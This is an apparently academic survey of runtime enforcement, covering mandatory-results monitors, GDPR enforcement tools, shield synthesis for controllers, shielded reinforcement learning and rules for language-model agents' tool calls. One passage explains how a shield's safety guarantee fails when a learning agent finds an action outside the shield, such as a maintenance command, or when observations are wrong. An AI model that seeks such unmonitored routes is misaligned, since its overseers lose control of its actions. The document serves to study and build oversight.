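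Khoury and Hallé (2015) concluded in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* that the renewal properties are only an upper bound on what real monitors can enforce. They sorted actions into four classes by whether the monitor can prevent them and whether it can insert them.

| Can prevent | Can insert | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Yes | No | Sending an email |
| No | Yes | A delay before the system processes a request |
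| No | No | A clock tick |

Earlier theories cover special cases. In the theory of edit automata, every action belongs in the first row. Schneider's monitors need only be able to prevent actions. Basin and colleagues' monitors can prevent some actions but cannot insert any.

Delaying an action takes both abilities, so a monitor can delay only the actions in the first row. If a policy requires waiting to see whether an email was proper, the monitor can block the email or let it go, but it can't hold the email until that is clear, as the edit automaton would.

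### Programs that wait for a result

Ligatti gives an even simpler program that edit automata can't describe, which reads a value and prints it:

x = input(); output(x)

An edit automaton that suppresses the call to input() will wait for the program's next action. But the program can't call output(x) until input() returns a value for x, so both wait forever. The theory of edit automata doesn't capture this deadlock because it models an execution as just a sequence of actions. In this model, actions don't return results, and the next action always arrives, whatever the monitor did with the previous ones.

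Ligatti and Reddy replaced this assumption in 2010 with the opposite one, that the target always waits for a result before it attempts another action. Their *mandatory results automaton* sits between the target and the system that carries out actions, such as an operating system. It works as follows:

1. The target attempts an action and waits.
2. The monitor either sends an action to the system or returns a result to the target.
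3. If the monitor sent an action, it waits for the system's result and then has the same choice again.
4. When the target receives a result, it can attempt its next action.

The automaton has a countable set Q of states, an initial state, and a set E of events, each of which is an action or a result. Its transition function δ maps a state and an incoming event to a new state and an outgoing event. If δ(q, e) = (q′, e′), a monitor in state q responds to e with e′ and moves to q′. The monitor may send a different action from the one the target attempted, and it may change a result before returning it.

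In one of Ligatti and Reddy's examples, an automaton asks the user for confirmation before a program shuts the computer down. Its two states record whether it is waiting for the user's answer.

| Incoming event | Waiting for an answer? | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| shutdown | No | Sends popupConfirm to the system and starts waiting |
| OK | Yes | Sends shutdown to the system and stops waiting |
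| cancel | Yes | Returns an empty result to the target and stops waiting |
| Anything else | No | Passes it on unchanged |

If the user cancels, the program receives its empty result and can continue. A truncation automaton would have had to halt it.

In another example, the monitor hides files. When the target asks for a directory listing, the monitor passes the request to the system. If the system returns foo.txt and .hidden, the monitor returns only foo.txt to the target. Many privacy and access-control policies similarly restrict what the target learns from an action it is allowed to perform. Earlier models couldn't express these policies because they had no results for the monitor to change.

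### Policies about the monitor's responses

An execution in this model records everything that enters and leaves the monitor. Writing *in* and *out* for the two directions, the hidden-file example is

ls (in); ls (out); {foo.txt, .hidden} (in); {foo.txt} (out)

A policy can therefore specify directly how the monitor must respond. In the hidden-files policy, an execution that stops after ls (in) is invalid, because the monitor must pass the request on. An execution that stops after ls (out) is valid, because the system may never return a listing. If the system does return one, the execution is invalid until the monitor returns the filtered version. Transparency needs no separate definition here, because a policy can require the monitor to pass an event on unchanged.

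Ligatti gives an exact condition for when a monitor can be sound for a policy P. There must be a set R of finite executions, which some program can list one by one, such that

1. R contains the empty execution;
2. for every execution in R and every event that could come in next, either P allows the monitor to stop there, or the monitor has a response that gives a valid execution in R; and
3. every invalid infinite execution has a prefix outside R, at a point where the monitor is about to receive an event.

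R contains the executions that the monitor can safely allow. The second condition ensures that the monitor always has an acceptable response, whatever the target or the system does. The third ensures that a series of acceptable responses can't produce an invalid infinite execution.

For hidden files, R can be the set of valid finite executions after which the monitor is ready for another event. After ls (in), the monitor sends ls to the system. After a listing, it returns the filtered listing. Each response makes the execution valid again and puts it back in R.

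This policy isn't a safety property, because ls (in) is invalid alone but valid once the monitor has responded. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) found that these monitors enforce all safety policies and some others, including a few nontrivial liveness policies. They can enforce the additional policies because a monitor controls its own responses, so it can guarantee that the right one follows an event. It can't guarantee what the target will do next.

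A monitor can safely fake a result only if it can predict the real one. In the sale, the monitor must respond to pay before the seller's program attempts serve. If it carries out the payment, the program may stop without providing the service. The monitor could instead return a made-up confirmation and carry out the payment when the program attempts serve, as the cash-machine monitor does with the cash. But if the bank then declines the payment, the program has already acted on a false confirmation.

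Ligatti also asks when a monitor can produce every valid execution and no invalid ones. For this, the policy must either prescribe a single response to each incoming event or require the monitor to stop. If a policy allowed the monitor to return either the filtered listing or an empty one, some monitor would be sound, but no deterministic monitor could produce all the valid executions.

According to Ligatti and Reddy, these automata are stronger than truncation automata and weaker than edit automata, which can wait for arbitrarily many further actions before deciding how to handle the first. They call their assumption that programs wait for each action's result conservative, since some programs continue without waiting. In a model between these automata and edit automata, the monitor would have to determine when the target is waiting, and for which action. Analysing the program in advance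 might reveal this, but they expect that to get complicated.

### Monitors that can cause actions

The delivery policy was unenforceable because a monitor that can only terminate the target cannot make a delivery. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) studies monitors that can *cause* some actions and *suppress* others.

In one example, a monitor controls a set of doors. It can prevent a door from opening and can close a door, but it can't hold a door open. It can only observe knocks, which sensors report.

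Several actions may happen at once in this model. At each step, the target reports the set D of actions it is about to perform. The monitor chooses a set S of actions to suppress and a set C of actions to cause, and the actions that take place are

(D \ S) ∪ C

A policy is enforceable if the monitor can always choose S and C so that the execution remains valid. Because the monitor has to restore validity at every step, all enforceable policies are still safety properties. But some safety properties can't be enforced, such as "nobody ever knocks", because the monitor can't prevent a knock.

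Aceto and co-authors also distinguish between a system's inputs and its outputs. A monitor can drop or replace a server's replies, but it can't stop a client from sending an invalid request, only keep the request from reaching the server. If the server is waiting for a value, the monitor may then have to supply a valid one so that the server can continue. A second monitor on the client's side could correct the request before it leaves, but the client is often inaccessible. Hublet and colleagues regard this distinction as a finer version of their own division of actions.

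Their policies can refer to data as well as time, as in the rule that no door may open again between two and five time units after it last opened. The rule applies separately to each door, however many there are. Finite automata can't express such rules in general, because the data values may come from an infinite set.

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary policy in this logic is enforceable, even among policies that depend only on the past and present. But Hublet and colleagues found a form in which every policy is enforceable. Each policy of this form forbids a situation that always involves either a suppressable action happening or a causable action not happening. The monitor can end the situation by suppressing the action in the first case or causing it in the second.

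Every enforceable policy that depends only on the past and present is equivalent to one of this form. But no algorithm can decide in every case whether a policy has such an equivalent, so the policy's author may have to find it by hand.

One correction can require another. Suppose a policy forbids opening door 1 and requires door 2 to close whenever door 1 does not open. If the target tries to open door 1, the monitor must suppress that action and then close door 2. The algorithm by Hublet and colleagues repeats its check after each round of corrections until nothing remains to correct. It assumes that no action is both suppressable and causable, because otherwise it might alternate forever between suppressing and causing the same action.

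A tool called EnfPoly implements the algorithm. It took between 40% and 90% less time than GREP on two of the three policies tested. On the third, it was faster when events were rare and up to 20% slower when they were frequent. In tests on randomly generated policies with data, EnfPoly took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event on average.

### Acting before a deadline

EnfPoly acts only when the target reports something, so it can't meet a deadline that arrives while the target is idle. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) lets the monitor also act just before each clock tick.

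Their examples come from the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. The monitor can suppress the use of personal data and cause its deletion. It can only observe three other actions: a user giving consent, a user requesting deletion, and the company claiming another legal ground for using the data. The first policy allows the system to use a user's data only if that user has consented or the company has claimed another legal ground. The monitor enforces it by suppressing every other use.

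The second policy requires the system to delete data within 30 days of a request. Suppose a user makes a request on day 0 and the system reports nothing else until day 50.

| Day | Days left | Monitor's action before the next tick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | None |
| 1 | 29 | None |
| 29 | 1 | None |
| 30 | 0 | Causes the deletion |

If the system deletes the data itself before the deadline, the obligation is met and the monitor does nothing. The monitor waits until the last moment to avoid interfering with a system that would have complied.

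The monitor can enforce the delivery policy in the same way if it can make the delivery itself. It can likewise enforce Schneider's deadline in seconds if it can always grant the resource. It may be unable to grant it, for example, if another user holds the resource and the monitor can't take it away.

Such a monitor must also be fast enough. For the guarantee to hold, the interval t between ticks must satisfy

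t > δ_S + 2δ_C + δ_M

Here δ_S is the longest time the target may need to report its actions and carry out the monitor's commands, δ_C is the longest time a message may take in one direction, and δ_M is the longest time the monitor may need to decide. This is easy to satisfy when the deadline is in days, but when it is in milliseconds, a slow network connection could make the policy unenforceable.

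### What the tools can handle

Hublet and colleagues implemented the 2024 method in a tool, WhyEnf. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) presents WhyEnf's successor, EnfGuard, which also supports calculations on data. One of its policies requires an alert when a data center's servers have rebooted unusually often in the last 30 minutes, according to a statistical test for outliers.

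If a policy involves calculations, a monitor that causes actions may have to keep causing them forever. Suppose that whenever action A occurs with a number x, it must also occur with x + 1. If the monitor can comply only by causing actions, a single A(1) forces it to cause A(2), then A(3), and so on. EnfGuard rejects such policies before it starts. It lets the monitor compute new values for the actions it causes only if those values can't lead to an endless series of further actions.

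Hublet and colleagues tested EnfGuard on 39 policies by replaying recorded and artificial logs at increasing speed. EnfGuard could express all 39, compared with 17 for WhyEnf and 7 for EnfPoly. It kept up with real time on all but one, a policy for a large distributed computing platform.

EnfGuard's speed depended heavily on the policy. On a log of almost 9.5 million events from a Nokia project that collected data from mobile phones, it handled between about 3,000 and 14,000 events per second, while the original system had produced about 100 per second. On fraud-detection policies that combine data from many events, EnfGuard handled between 20 and 640 events per second. MonPoly, a tool that detects violations but doesn't prevent them, handled 5,120 per second on the same policies. On the largest data-protection policy, EnfGuard handled 810 events per second and WhyEnf handled 25.

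EnfGuard's longest response time was below 20 milliseconds for most policies. These figures correspond to δ_M in the condition above. A recorded log can't carry out commands, so the tests don't measure how long a live system would take to delete a user's data after the monitor issues the command.

The system's developers therefore have to ensure that the monitor can cause or suppress an action. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, 2024) makes this part of the specification, which lists whether the monitor can observe, cause or suppress each kind of event. These capabilities depend on what the system can do and how it connects to the monitor, so the same legal rule can be enforceable in one company's system but not in another's. If a company keeps backups that its software can't erase, a command to delete a user's data removes only some of the copies, but the monitor still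 records the data as deleted.

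## Shields: enforcement with no delay

A program can often wait while a monitor decides what to do with a payment, but a traffic light has to show something at every moment. Halting its controller would leave the lights unchanged, and delaying a change to red would leave them green. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields for such controllers.

### Correcting outputs as they appear

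A traffic-light controller is a reactive system, which runs in an endless series of steps. At each step it reads an input x, such as whether an emergency vehicle is approaching, and must produce an output y, here the state of the lights, before the next step begins. Bloem and colleagues model such a system as a finite-state machine, where δ(q, x) is the next state and λ(q, x) is the output for state q and input x.

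The shield is a machine of the same kind, placed after the controller. It reads the pair (x, y) and outputs y′, which replaces y in the same step. The controller does not receive y′, so it continues as if y had taken effect.

Bloem and colleagues designed shields with computer hardware in mind. Engineers can sometimes prove that a circuit design obeys a rule, but the proof may be infeasible if the design is complex, and impossible if a supplier keeps the source code secret. They can also generate a correct controller automatically, but only from a specification that describes everything the controller should do. A shield needs only the few critical rules, and it works with any controller, so nobody has to analyse the controller first.

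A shield has to meet two requirements:

- *Correctness*: the combined system satisfies the rules, whatever the controller does.
- *Minimum interference*: the shield changes the controller's output only if necessary, and as little as possible.

Without the second requirement, a shield could satisfy most traffic rules by keeping every light red. The controller may also do useful things that the rules don't cover, such as adapting to the time of day, and a shield that rarely interferes preserves most of them.

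According to Bloem and colleagues, the earlier monitors, which halt the target, edit its actions or store them, don't suit a reactive system. A shield can't halt the system or add or remove a time step, and it has to correct a bad output immediately, without information about later inputs and outputs.

### A faulty traffic light

Their main example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road, with three rules:

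1. The two roads never have a green light at the same time.
2. Both lights are red whenever an emergency vehicle is approaching.
3. The green light never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both are red.

The first two rules concern single steps, so a shield for them needs no memory and consists of three logic gates. A shield for the third rule has to remember the previous lights. The shield that Bloem and colleagues' tool generated for all three rules has 5 one-bit memory cells and 41 gates, and generating it took a fraction of a second.

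They tested this shield on an existing controller to which they had added two bugs. If the last car left the farm road at a particular moment, the controller turned the highway light green without the step in between. When an emergency vehicle approached, the controller turned only the highway light red. The table shows four steps of the test.

| Step | Emergency vehicle | Controller: highway, farm road | Shield: highway, farm road |
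|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | Red, green | Red, green |
| 7 | No | Green, red | Red, red |
| 8 | No | Green, red | Green, red |
| 12 | Yes | Red, green | Red, red |

The shield changed the output only at steps 7 and 12. At step 7, it could also have complied by leaving the farm road's light green. But the controller gave the highway a green light again at step 8, so the shield would have had to correct that step too.

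After a correction, it may be unclear which outputs to expect next. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller outputs green for both roads. The controller could have complied by outputting red for both or green for the farm road alone. To avoid counting one mistake twice, the shield tracks both possibilities and treats the next output as a second violation only if it is consistent with neither.

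Bloem and colleagues also limit how long a correction may last. A *k-stabilizing* shield may deviate from the controller for at most k consecutive steps, starting with the step of the violation. If the controller makes another mistake during this time, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its outputs close to the controller's. The traffic-light shield has k = 1.

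For some policies, no k is large enough. Suppose a controller must choose mode A or mode B at the first step and keep it forever, but its first output is neither. The shield then has to choose a mode, and the controller may output the other one from then on, so the shield may have to correct every later step because of a single mistake. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017), the journal version, added shields that guarantee a quick recovery where one is possible. Elsewhere, these shields choose the correction that ends soonest if later inputs and outputs are favorable.

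In a second test, the controller was an arbiter, which decides when components of a chip may use a shared connection. The rule forbade starting a transfer during a locked transfer of length four. The arbiter miscounted and tried to start the next transfer one step early, and the shield blocked it. Because the arbiter did not receive the correction, it behaved for the next few steps as if the blocked transfer were running. The shield's output then matched the arbiter's again, but the blocked transfer never took place.

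The time to generate a shield rose steeply with the number of rules. For three of the arbiter's rules, whose combined automaton had 12 states, the tool took 0.1 seconds. One combination of four rules, with 18 states, took 242 seconds, and three other combinations had not finished after an hour. Bloem and colleagues expected this to matter little in practice, because a system's critical rules are usually few and simple.

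### Which powers of an edit automaton remain

In edit automata terms, a shield that changes an output suppresses one action and inserts another in the same step. A shield cannot use suppression or insertion in any other way.

| Ability | Edit automaton | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Let an action pass | Yes | Yes |
| Replace one action with another | Yes | Yes |
| Suppress an action and output nothing | Yes | No |
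| Output several actions in a row before reading the next | Yes | No |
| Hold an action back and release it later | Yes | No |
| Halt the target | Yes | No |

If "do nothing" is one of the possible outputs, a shield can use it as a replacement. A shield can also hold the controller's output from step 4 and emit it at step 5. But it must then emit something else at step 4 and drop the controller's own output for step 5, so the execution changes at both steps.

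Edit automata can enforce more than safety properties because they can hold actions back. Without that ability, the class of enforceable policies shrinks again. The proof about precise enforcement assumes that the target may stop at any time, which a reactive system never does, but the argument for truncation automata still applies.

When a shield changes an invalid execution at some step, it makes the same change to every execution that begins the same way. If it never changes a valid execution, all of those executions must be invalid, so the policy is a safety property.

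A shield that may change valid executions can enforce more policies than one that may not. It could enforce "eventually audit" by replacing the controller's first output with an audit, even if the controller would have audited at the second step, but minimum interference forbids this. As Könighofer and colleagues explain, a shield that intervenes only when necessary would keep postponing the audit, because a later audit could always satisfy the policy. The shield would therefore never intervene. They instead designed shields whose corrections preserve liveness properties that the controller already satisfies.

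*Follow the STARs* (2025) guarantees compliance but interferes more with the agent. One condition it covers is that an agent may take an action a in a state q only finitely often. The shield subtracts a fixed amount γ from the probability of a for each time the agent has taken it there. With γ = 0.1, the probability is zero after at most ten uses, so every execution complies. But the shield also prevents an agent from taking the action 15 times and then stopping, which would also comply.

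The other way to enforce such a rule is to add a deadline, which turns it into a safety property. Bloem and colleagues did this for several common liveness rules. With a limit of 256 steps for "p must eventually happen", their tool took 33 seconds and produced a shield of 134 gates. Shields were much harder to build for a rule that p must happen after q and before r, where raising the limit from 12 steps to 16 increased the time from 5.4 to 377 seconds and the size from 2,901 to 13,140 gates.

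### A safe reply at every step

A shield may be unable to enforce even a safety property, because it must always have an acceptable output available. A truncation automaton can halt a valid execution and the result is still valid, but a shield cannot halt.

Consider a car on a road divided into cells, with d free cells between the car and a wall. At each step, the controller changes the speed v by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then moves v cells. The speed can't fall below 0. The policy is that the car never hits the wall, so d must never become negative.

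Suppose that d = 3 and v = 2. The controller has three choices.

| Change of speed | New v | New d | Cells needed to stop | Can the car still stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | No |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |

None of these choices breaks the rule immediately. After accelerating, the car is in the last free cell with a speed of 3, so even if it brakes, it moves another 2 cells at the next step and crashes. A shield that checked only whether the current output breaks the rule would let the car accelerate and then have no valid output left.

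The shield therefore has to keep the car in states from which it can still stop. If the car brakes at every step from speed v, it moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 0. In total, it needs

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

cells. No other sequence of speed changes stops it in a shorter distance, so the safe states are exactly those with

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

From every safe state, the shield has a reply that leads to another safe state. If v = 0, the car can stay where it is. Otherwise it can brake, which reduces the speed to v − 1 and leaves d − (v − 1) free cells. Since d is at least v(v − 1)/2, the number of free cells left is at least (v − 1)(v − 2)/2, the stopping distance at the new speed.

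In Basin and colleagues' terms, the change of speed is controllable, but the movement that follows is only-observable, like a clock tick. The crash happens during a movement, when the shield can no longer prevent it. Under the stricter policy "always remain able to stop", the violation happens earlier, at a change of speed, where the shield can act. To enforce this policy, the shield has to make the car brake. Basin and colleagues' monitors couldn't enforce even this stricter policy here, because they can only terminate the controller, and the car would continue toward the wall at its current speed.

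### Inputs as moves in a game

The car's controller has no inputs, so the shield can predict the result of every choice. When a controller does have inputs, the shield must allow for any input that may come. Bloem and colleagues treat this as a game in which an opponent chooses the input at each step and the shield then chooses the output. The shield loses if the execution ever breaks a rule. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the shield can avoid losing, whatever the opponent does.

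We can compute the winning region by elimination:

1. Start with all states that do not themselves break a rule.
2. Remove each state in which, for some input, every output leads to a state outside the set.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing more to remove.

For the car, the first round removes the state d = 0, v = 3, because even braking leads to a crash. The second round removes the state d = 3, v = 4, because braking leads to d = 0, v = 3 and the other choices lead to an immediate crash. The remaining states are those with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

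If the opponent can make the brakes fail once, for a single step in which the speed stays the same, the worst moment is the first attempt to brake, when the car is fastest. The car then moves v cells before it starts to slow down, so it needs v + v(v − 1)/2 = v(v + 1)/2 cells to stop. The shield has to keep this distance as long as the failure may still come. At d = 3 and v = 2, the car has exactly the 3 cells it needs. Keeping the same speed for another step would leave 1 cell when the car still needs 3, so the shield must brake immediately.

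A shield exists only if the starting state is in the winning region. Even then, the region may be too small to be useful. Suppose we add a fourth rule to the traffic light example, that a green light must last at least three steps. If an emergency vehicle arrives one step after a light turns green, the second rule requires red and the fourth requires green. The opponent can always cause this conflict, so every state with a newly green light is outside the winning region. The only correct shield keeps both lights red forever, even if no emergency vehicle ever comes. Yet each of the four rules is a safety property and is easy to enforce alone.

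### Minimum interference and transparency

Unlike transparency, minimum interference also covers invalid executions. In their general definition, Bloem and colleagues measure how far the shield's outputs are from the controller's and how badly the controller's execution violates the policy. The first number must not exceed the second, so small violations lead to small corrections. This is a form of the predictability that Bielova and Massacci wanted from edit automata.

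*Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) describes a tool that lets the shield's author set limits on deviation that the shield must never exceed. The tool then tries to minimise the total number of output bits the shield changes.

A shield may not be transparent, though, because it can change valid executions. Suppose the car with unreliable brakes is at d = 3 and v = 2, and its controller keeps the speed at 2 for one more step, then brakes. If the brakes work, the car stops in the last free cell, so the controller's execution is valid. The shield changes it anyway, because a crash was still possible when it had to decide.

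Bloem and colleagues give an example with one input i and one output o, each 0 or 1. The output should match the input. After a mismatch, the policy fails if the next input is 1, but the mismatch does no harm if the next input is 0. The shield can't change i, so it corrects every mismatch immediately by changing o.

Bloem and colleagues' general definition doesn't permit this. A valid execution counts as zero violation, so the shield may not deviate from it at all, and they conclude that an optimal shield never deviates while a violation is still avoidable. But a shield that waited could not prevent a violation if the next input was 1, so no shield meets the general definition for this policy. Their construction uses a more practical standard that lets the shield intervene as soon as a violation is unavoidable for *some* future inputs. Könighofer and colleagues state this standard explicitly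 two years later, calling an output wrong if the environment can force a violation after it.

A shield can be both sound and fully transparent only if, whenever an execution could still turn out valid, the shield has a reply to each possible next input that keeps a valid outcome possible. Basin and colleagues' condition for halting monitors is similar, since it requires every violation to happen at an action the monitor can prevent. If the policy doesn't meet the shield's condition, its author can replace it with the stricter policy "stay in the winning region". A shield is transparent for the stricter policy, but that policy excludes executions that leave the winning region and still turn out valid under the original policy.

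### Correcting the inputs too

In *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016), Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues developed a second model of enforcement without delay. Their enforcer can edit both the program's inputs and its outputs. At each step, it reads the input x and passes x′ to the program, then reads the program's output y and releases y′. It has to choose x′ before it receives y.

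Let E(σ) be the sequence of input-output pairs that the enforcer produces from σ. Besides soundness, the main requirements are

- *instantaneity*: E(σ) has the same length as σ;
- *transparency*: if E(σ); (x, y) satisfies the policy, the enforcer leaves (x, y) unchanged.

Instantaneity excludes halting, delaying, and adding or removing steps. Transparency here is the same step-by-step rule as in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*.

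Pinisetty and colleagues represent a safety policy as a finite automaton with one violating state. They prove that the policy is enforceable if and only if every other reachable state has at least one pair (x, y) that doesn't lead to the violating state.

If every state has such a pair, the enforcer can output it whenever a correction is needed. Conversely, suppose some state has none, and let σ be a sequence that leads there. Every prefix of σ satisfies the policy, so by transparency the enforcer must pass σ on unchanged. By instantaneity, it must also output a pair at the next step, but every pair it could output violates the policy.

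The rule that the car must not hit the wall is therefore unenforceable in this model. At d = 3 and v = 2, accelerating breaks no rule, so the enforcer has to allow it. Pinisetty and colleagues address this by changing the policy. They merge each dead-end state with the violating state and repeat until no dead ends remain. For the car, this again leaves the states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. The method fails if the initial state is a dead end. In *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events*, Renard, Falcone and colleagues point to a similar technique in the older theory of supervisory control, where engineers build a supervisor from a model of the system by removing forbidden states and the uncontrollable events that lead to them.

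Unlike a shield, which needs an acceptable output for every input, Pinisetty and colleagues' enforcer needs only one acceptable input-output pair, because it can also change the input. In the traffic example with four rules, a newly green light is therefore not a dead end in their model. When the emergency vehicle arrives, the enforcer can change the input to "no emergency vehicle" and leave the light green. The edited sequence satisfies all four rules, even though the actual emergency vehicle is still waiting at the crossing.

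Editing inputs makes sense when the input is likely to be wrong. Pinisetty and colleagues mention sensors that fail or come under attack. In their main test, a pacemaker received faulty signals from a simulated heart. One rule was that signals from the heart's upper and lower chambers must not arrive simultaneously, and the enforcer corrected the input when they did. It also prevented the pacemaker from stimulating both chambers at once. On a small 1 GHz processor, the enforcer increased the average time per step from 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds, or 12%. For smaller programs, the increase was as high as 39%.

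Rules for physical equipment often include time limits, and Pinisetty and colleagues added support for them in *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). Their enforcer still acts only at fixed ticks, but a car, for example, keeps moving between them. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* describes an enforcer that predicts the car's motion until the next tick and can insert a command before then.

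The test case is a cruise control that must stay more than 10 meters behind the car ahead. The policy's states come from a curve of the highest safe speed at each distance, which serves the same purpose as v(v − 1)/2 in the example of the car and the wall. Ticks are one second apart, and the faulty controller accelerates when it shouldn't. At 5.22 seconds, between two ticks, the enforcer inserts a command to stop accelerating. At 9 seconds it suppresses another attempt to accelerate, and at 10.67 seconds it makes the car slow down. Without these corrections, the distance would have fallen below 10 meters.

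This enforcer can also delay a command slightly. The controller first tries to accelerate at 1 second, when the gap is still too small, and the enforcer lets the car accelerate at 1.29 seconds. It can wait because, at each tick of the delay, it can output an instruction to continue as before. That instruction is safe only while the car's current motion is safe, so the enforcer still needs an acceptable command available whenever the motion has to change.

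## What a shield can guarantee for a learning or language-model agent

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It has to try bad actions to discover that they are bad, and its behavior changes throughout training, so nobody can prove in advance that it will follow a rule. A shield doesn't need such a proof because it works with any controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) therefore adapted the shields of Bloem and colleagues to learning agents.

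### A shield around a learning agent

One of their examples is a hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and has to learn which water levels save the most energy. There are two rules:

- The level must stay above 0 and below 100 liters.
- After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds.

An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and 0 to 1 liters per second flow out. The shield lets the agent open the valve only at 93 liters or less, because the next three seconds could add 6 liters. It lets the agent close it only at 4 liters or more, because three seconds could drain 3 liters.

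These limits come from the same kind of game as in the traffic light example. The opponent chooses how the water level changes, within a simplified *model* of the environment, and the shield chooses the valve setting. The model contains the flow rates but can leave out the heater, since neither rule depends on it. The game has 602 states, and generating the shield took less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. It can come before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the agent and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. In the second case, the agent can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one.

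Shields have been tested in several simulations. Without a shield, a car learning to drive around a block was still crashing at the end of training. With one, it never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, a shield prevented all violations of two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing how well the agent learned to play.

*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys later enforcers and divides them into those for discrete actions, such as opening a valve, and those for continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. Enforcers built from games like the one for the tank are discrete, because those games need a finite set of actions.

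### The guarantee and its conditions

Let W be the winning region of the game. In state g, after observation l, the shield releases an action a only if the next state δ(g, l, a) is in W. This gives the following guarantee:

*For any agent, trained or not, no execution violates the safety property, provided that*

1. *every relevant action passes through the shield, and the shield's observations are correct;*
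2. *the environment never does anything that the model rules out; and*
3. *the starting state is in W.*

The guarantee holds because the system starts in W and the shield keeps it there. From any state in W, whatever the environment does within the model, at least one action keeps the system in W, and the shield releases only such actions. No state in W breaks the rule, so the system never breaks it. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's training or abilities. A clever agent can still cause a violation, but only by making one of the conditions false.

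A shield's guarantee can fail if an action bypasses the shield or if its observations are wrong. Suppose the agent finds a maintenance command that opens a second valve, which the shield doesn't control. The tank can then overflow even though the shield handles the first valve correctly. Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation happens at an action it can prevent. If instead the gauge reads 5 liters too low, the shield lets the agent open the valve at a true level of 98 liters. In Seaquest, the shield avoided wrong observations by reading the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, while the agent had only the images on the screen.

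*The environment departs from the model.* Suppose a pressure surge pushes in 3 liters per second while nothing flows out. If the agent opens the valve at 93 liters, the level rises to 96, 99 and then 102. Alshiekh and colleagues' correctness proof shows that a violation can happen only after the environment has departed from the model. In their game, every state after such a departure is a win for the shield, so from then on the shield permits every action. In Basin and colleagues' terms, the execution lies outside U, the set of possible executions, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

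A more cautious model that allows 3 liters per second would prevent this overflow, but the agent could then open the valve only at 90 liters or less. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model the main downside of their method, but they argue that it is unavoidable because there is otherwise no way to know which actions are safe in which states. Other shields are designed for probabilistic safety, the subject of *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

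*A shield may have no safe reply at the start.* Suppose an operator installs the shield when the tank holds 98 liters and the valve has just opened. The next second could bring the level to 100, but closing the valve would break the three-second rule. Enough water may flow out to keep the level below 100, but no shield can guarantee that. The starting state is outside the winning region, so it doesn't meet Bloem and colleagues' condition for a shield.

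### Lost reward and unfinished tasks

A shield that interferes as little as possible can still block the action that would earn the most reward. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and the observations so far, a violation could follow whatever the agent did next. The actual environment may not be one of these. If people always draw hot water in the evening, opening the valve at 94 liters might be harmless and save energy, but the shield blocks it because the model also allows an evening when nobody draws any.

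Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on shielded ones, provided the agent can observe the shield's state and the shield's rule for choosing replacement actions doesn't change over time. However, the algorithm learns a policy for the shielded problem, and the best such policy may receive less reward than the best unshielded one.

The details of the shield also affect what the agent learns. In one experiment, a learning robot had to visit two regions of a grid while another robot circled between them. The learning robot found the best route only when it could submit three ranked actions and was not penalized for actions the shield corrected. Otherwise, it settled on a worse route.

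The shield has to stay in place after training. Penalizing unsafe choices discourages them but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them. Without penalties, the agent receives the reward for the action the shield substitutes, so it may have no reason to stop choosing the unsafe one.

The guarantee also does not cover finishing the task. In another grid experiment, the robot had to visit several regions without hitting a wall or staying too long on a bomb. A robot that moves back and forth between two empty cells forever obeys both rules but never finishes the task.

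### Rules for tool calls

A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*, structured requests such as send_email(to, body). A surrounding program carries out each call and returns the result to the model. A monitor between the model and this program can check a call before it takes effect.

The agent usually waits for each result, so the monitor can't hold a call back to find out what the agent would do next. Ligatti and Reddy's mandatory results automata therefore describe these monitors better than edit automata do. Refusing a call is usually safe because an unsent email does no damage while the agent reconsiders, whereas a shield for a moving car can't just refuse a command, since the car keeps moving.

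*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for rules about tool calls. A rule specifies a triggering event, a condition, and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, if the recipient isn't a verified family member, the agent must ask the user. The other possible responses are stopping the agent, running a predefined action, and having the language model reconsider. A condition can be any Python function of the user's request and the agent's actions so far, so a rule can depend on history.

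They tested AgentSpec in three settings:

- For an agent that writes and runs code, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions.
- A household robot had carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
- A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios in which it had previously broken it.

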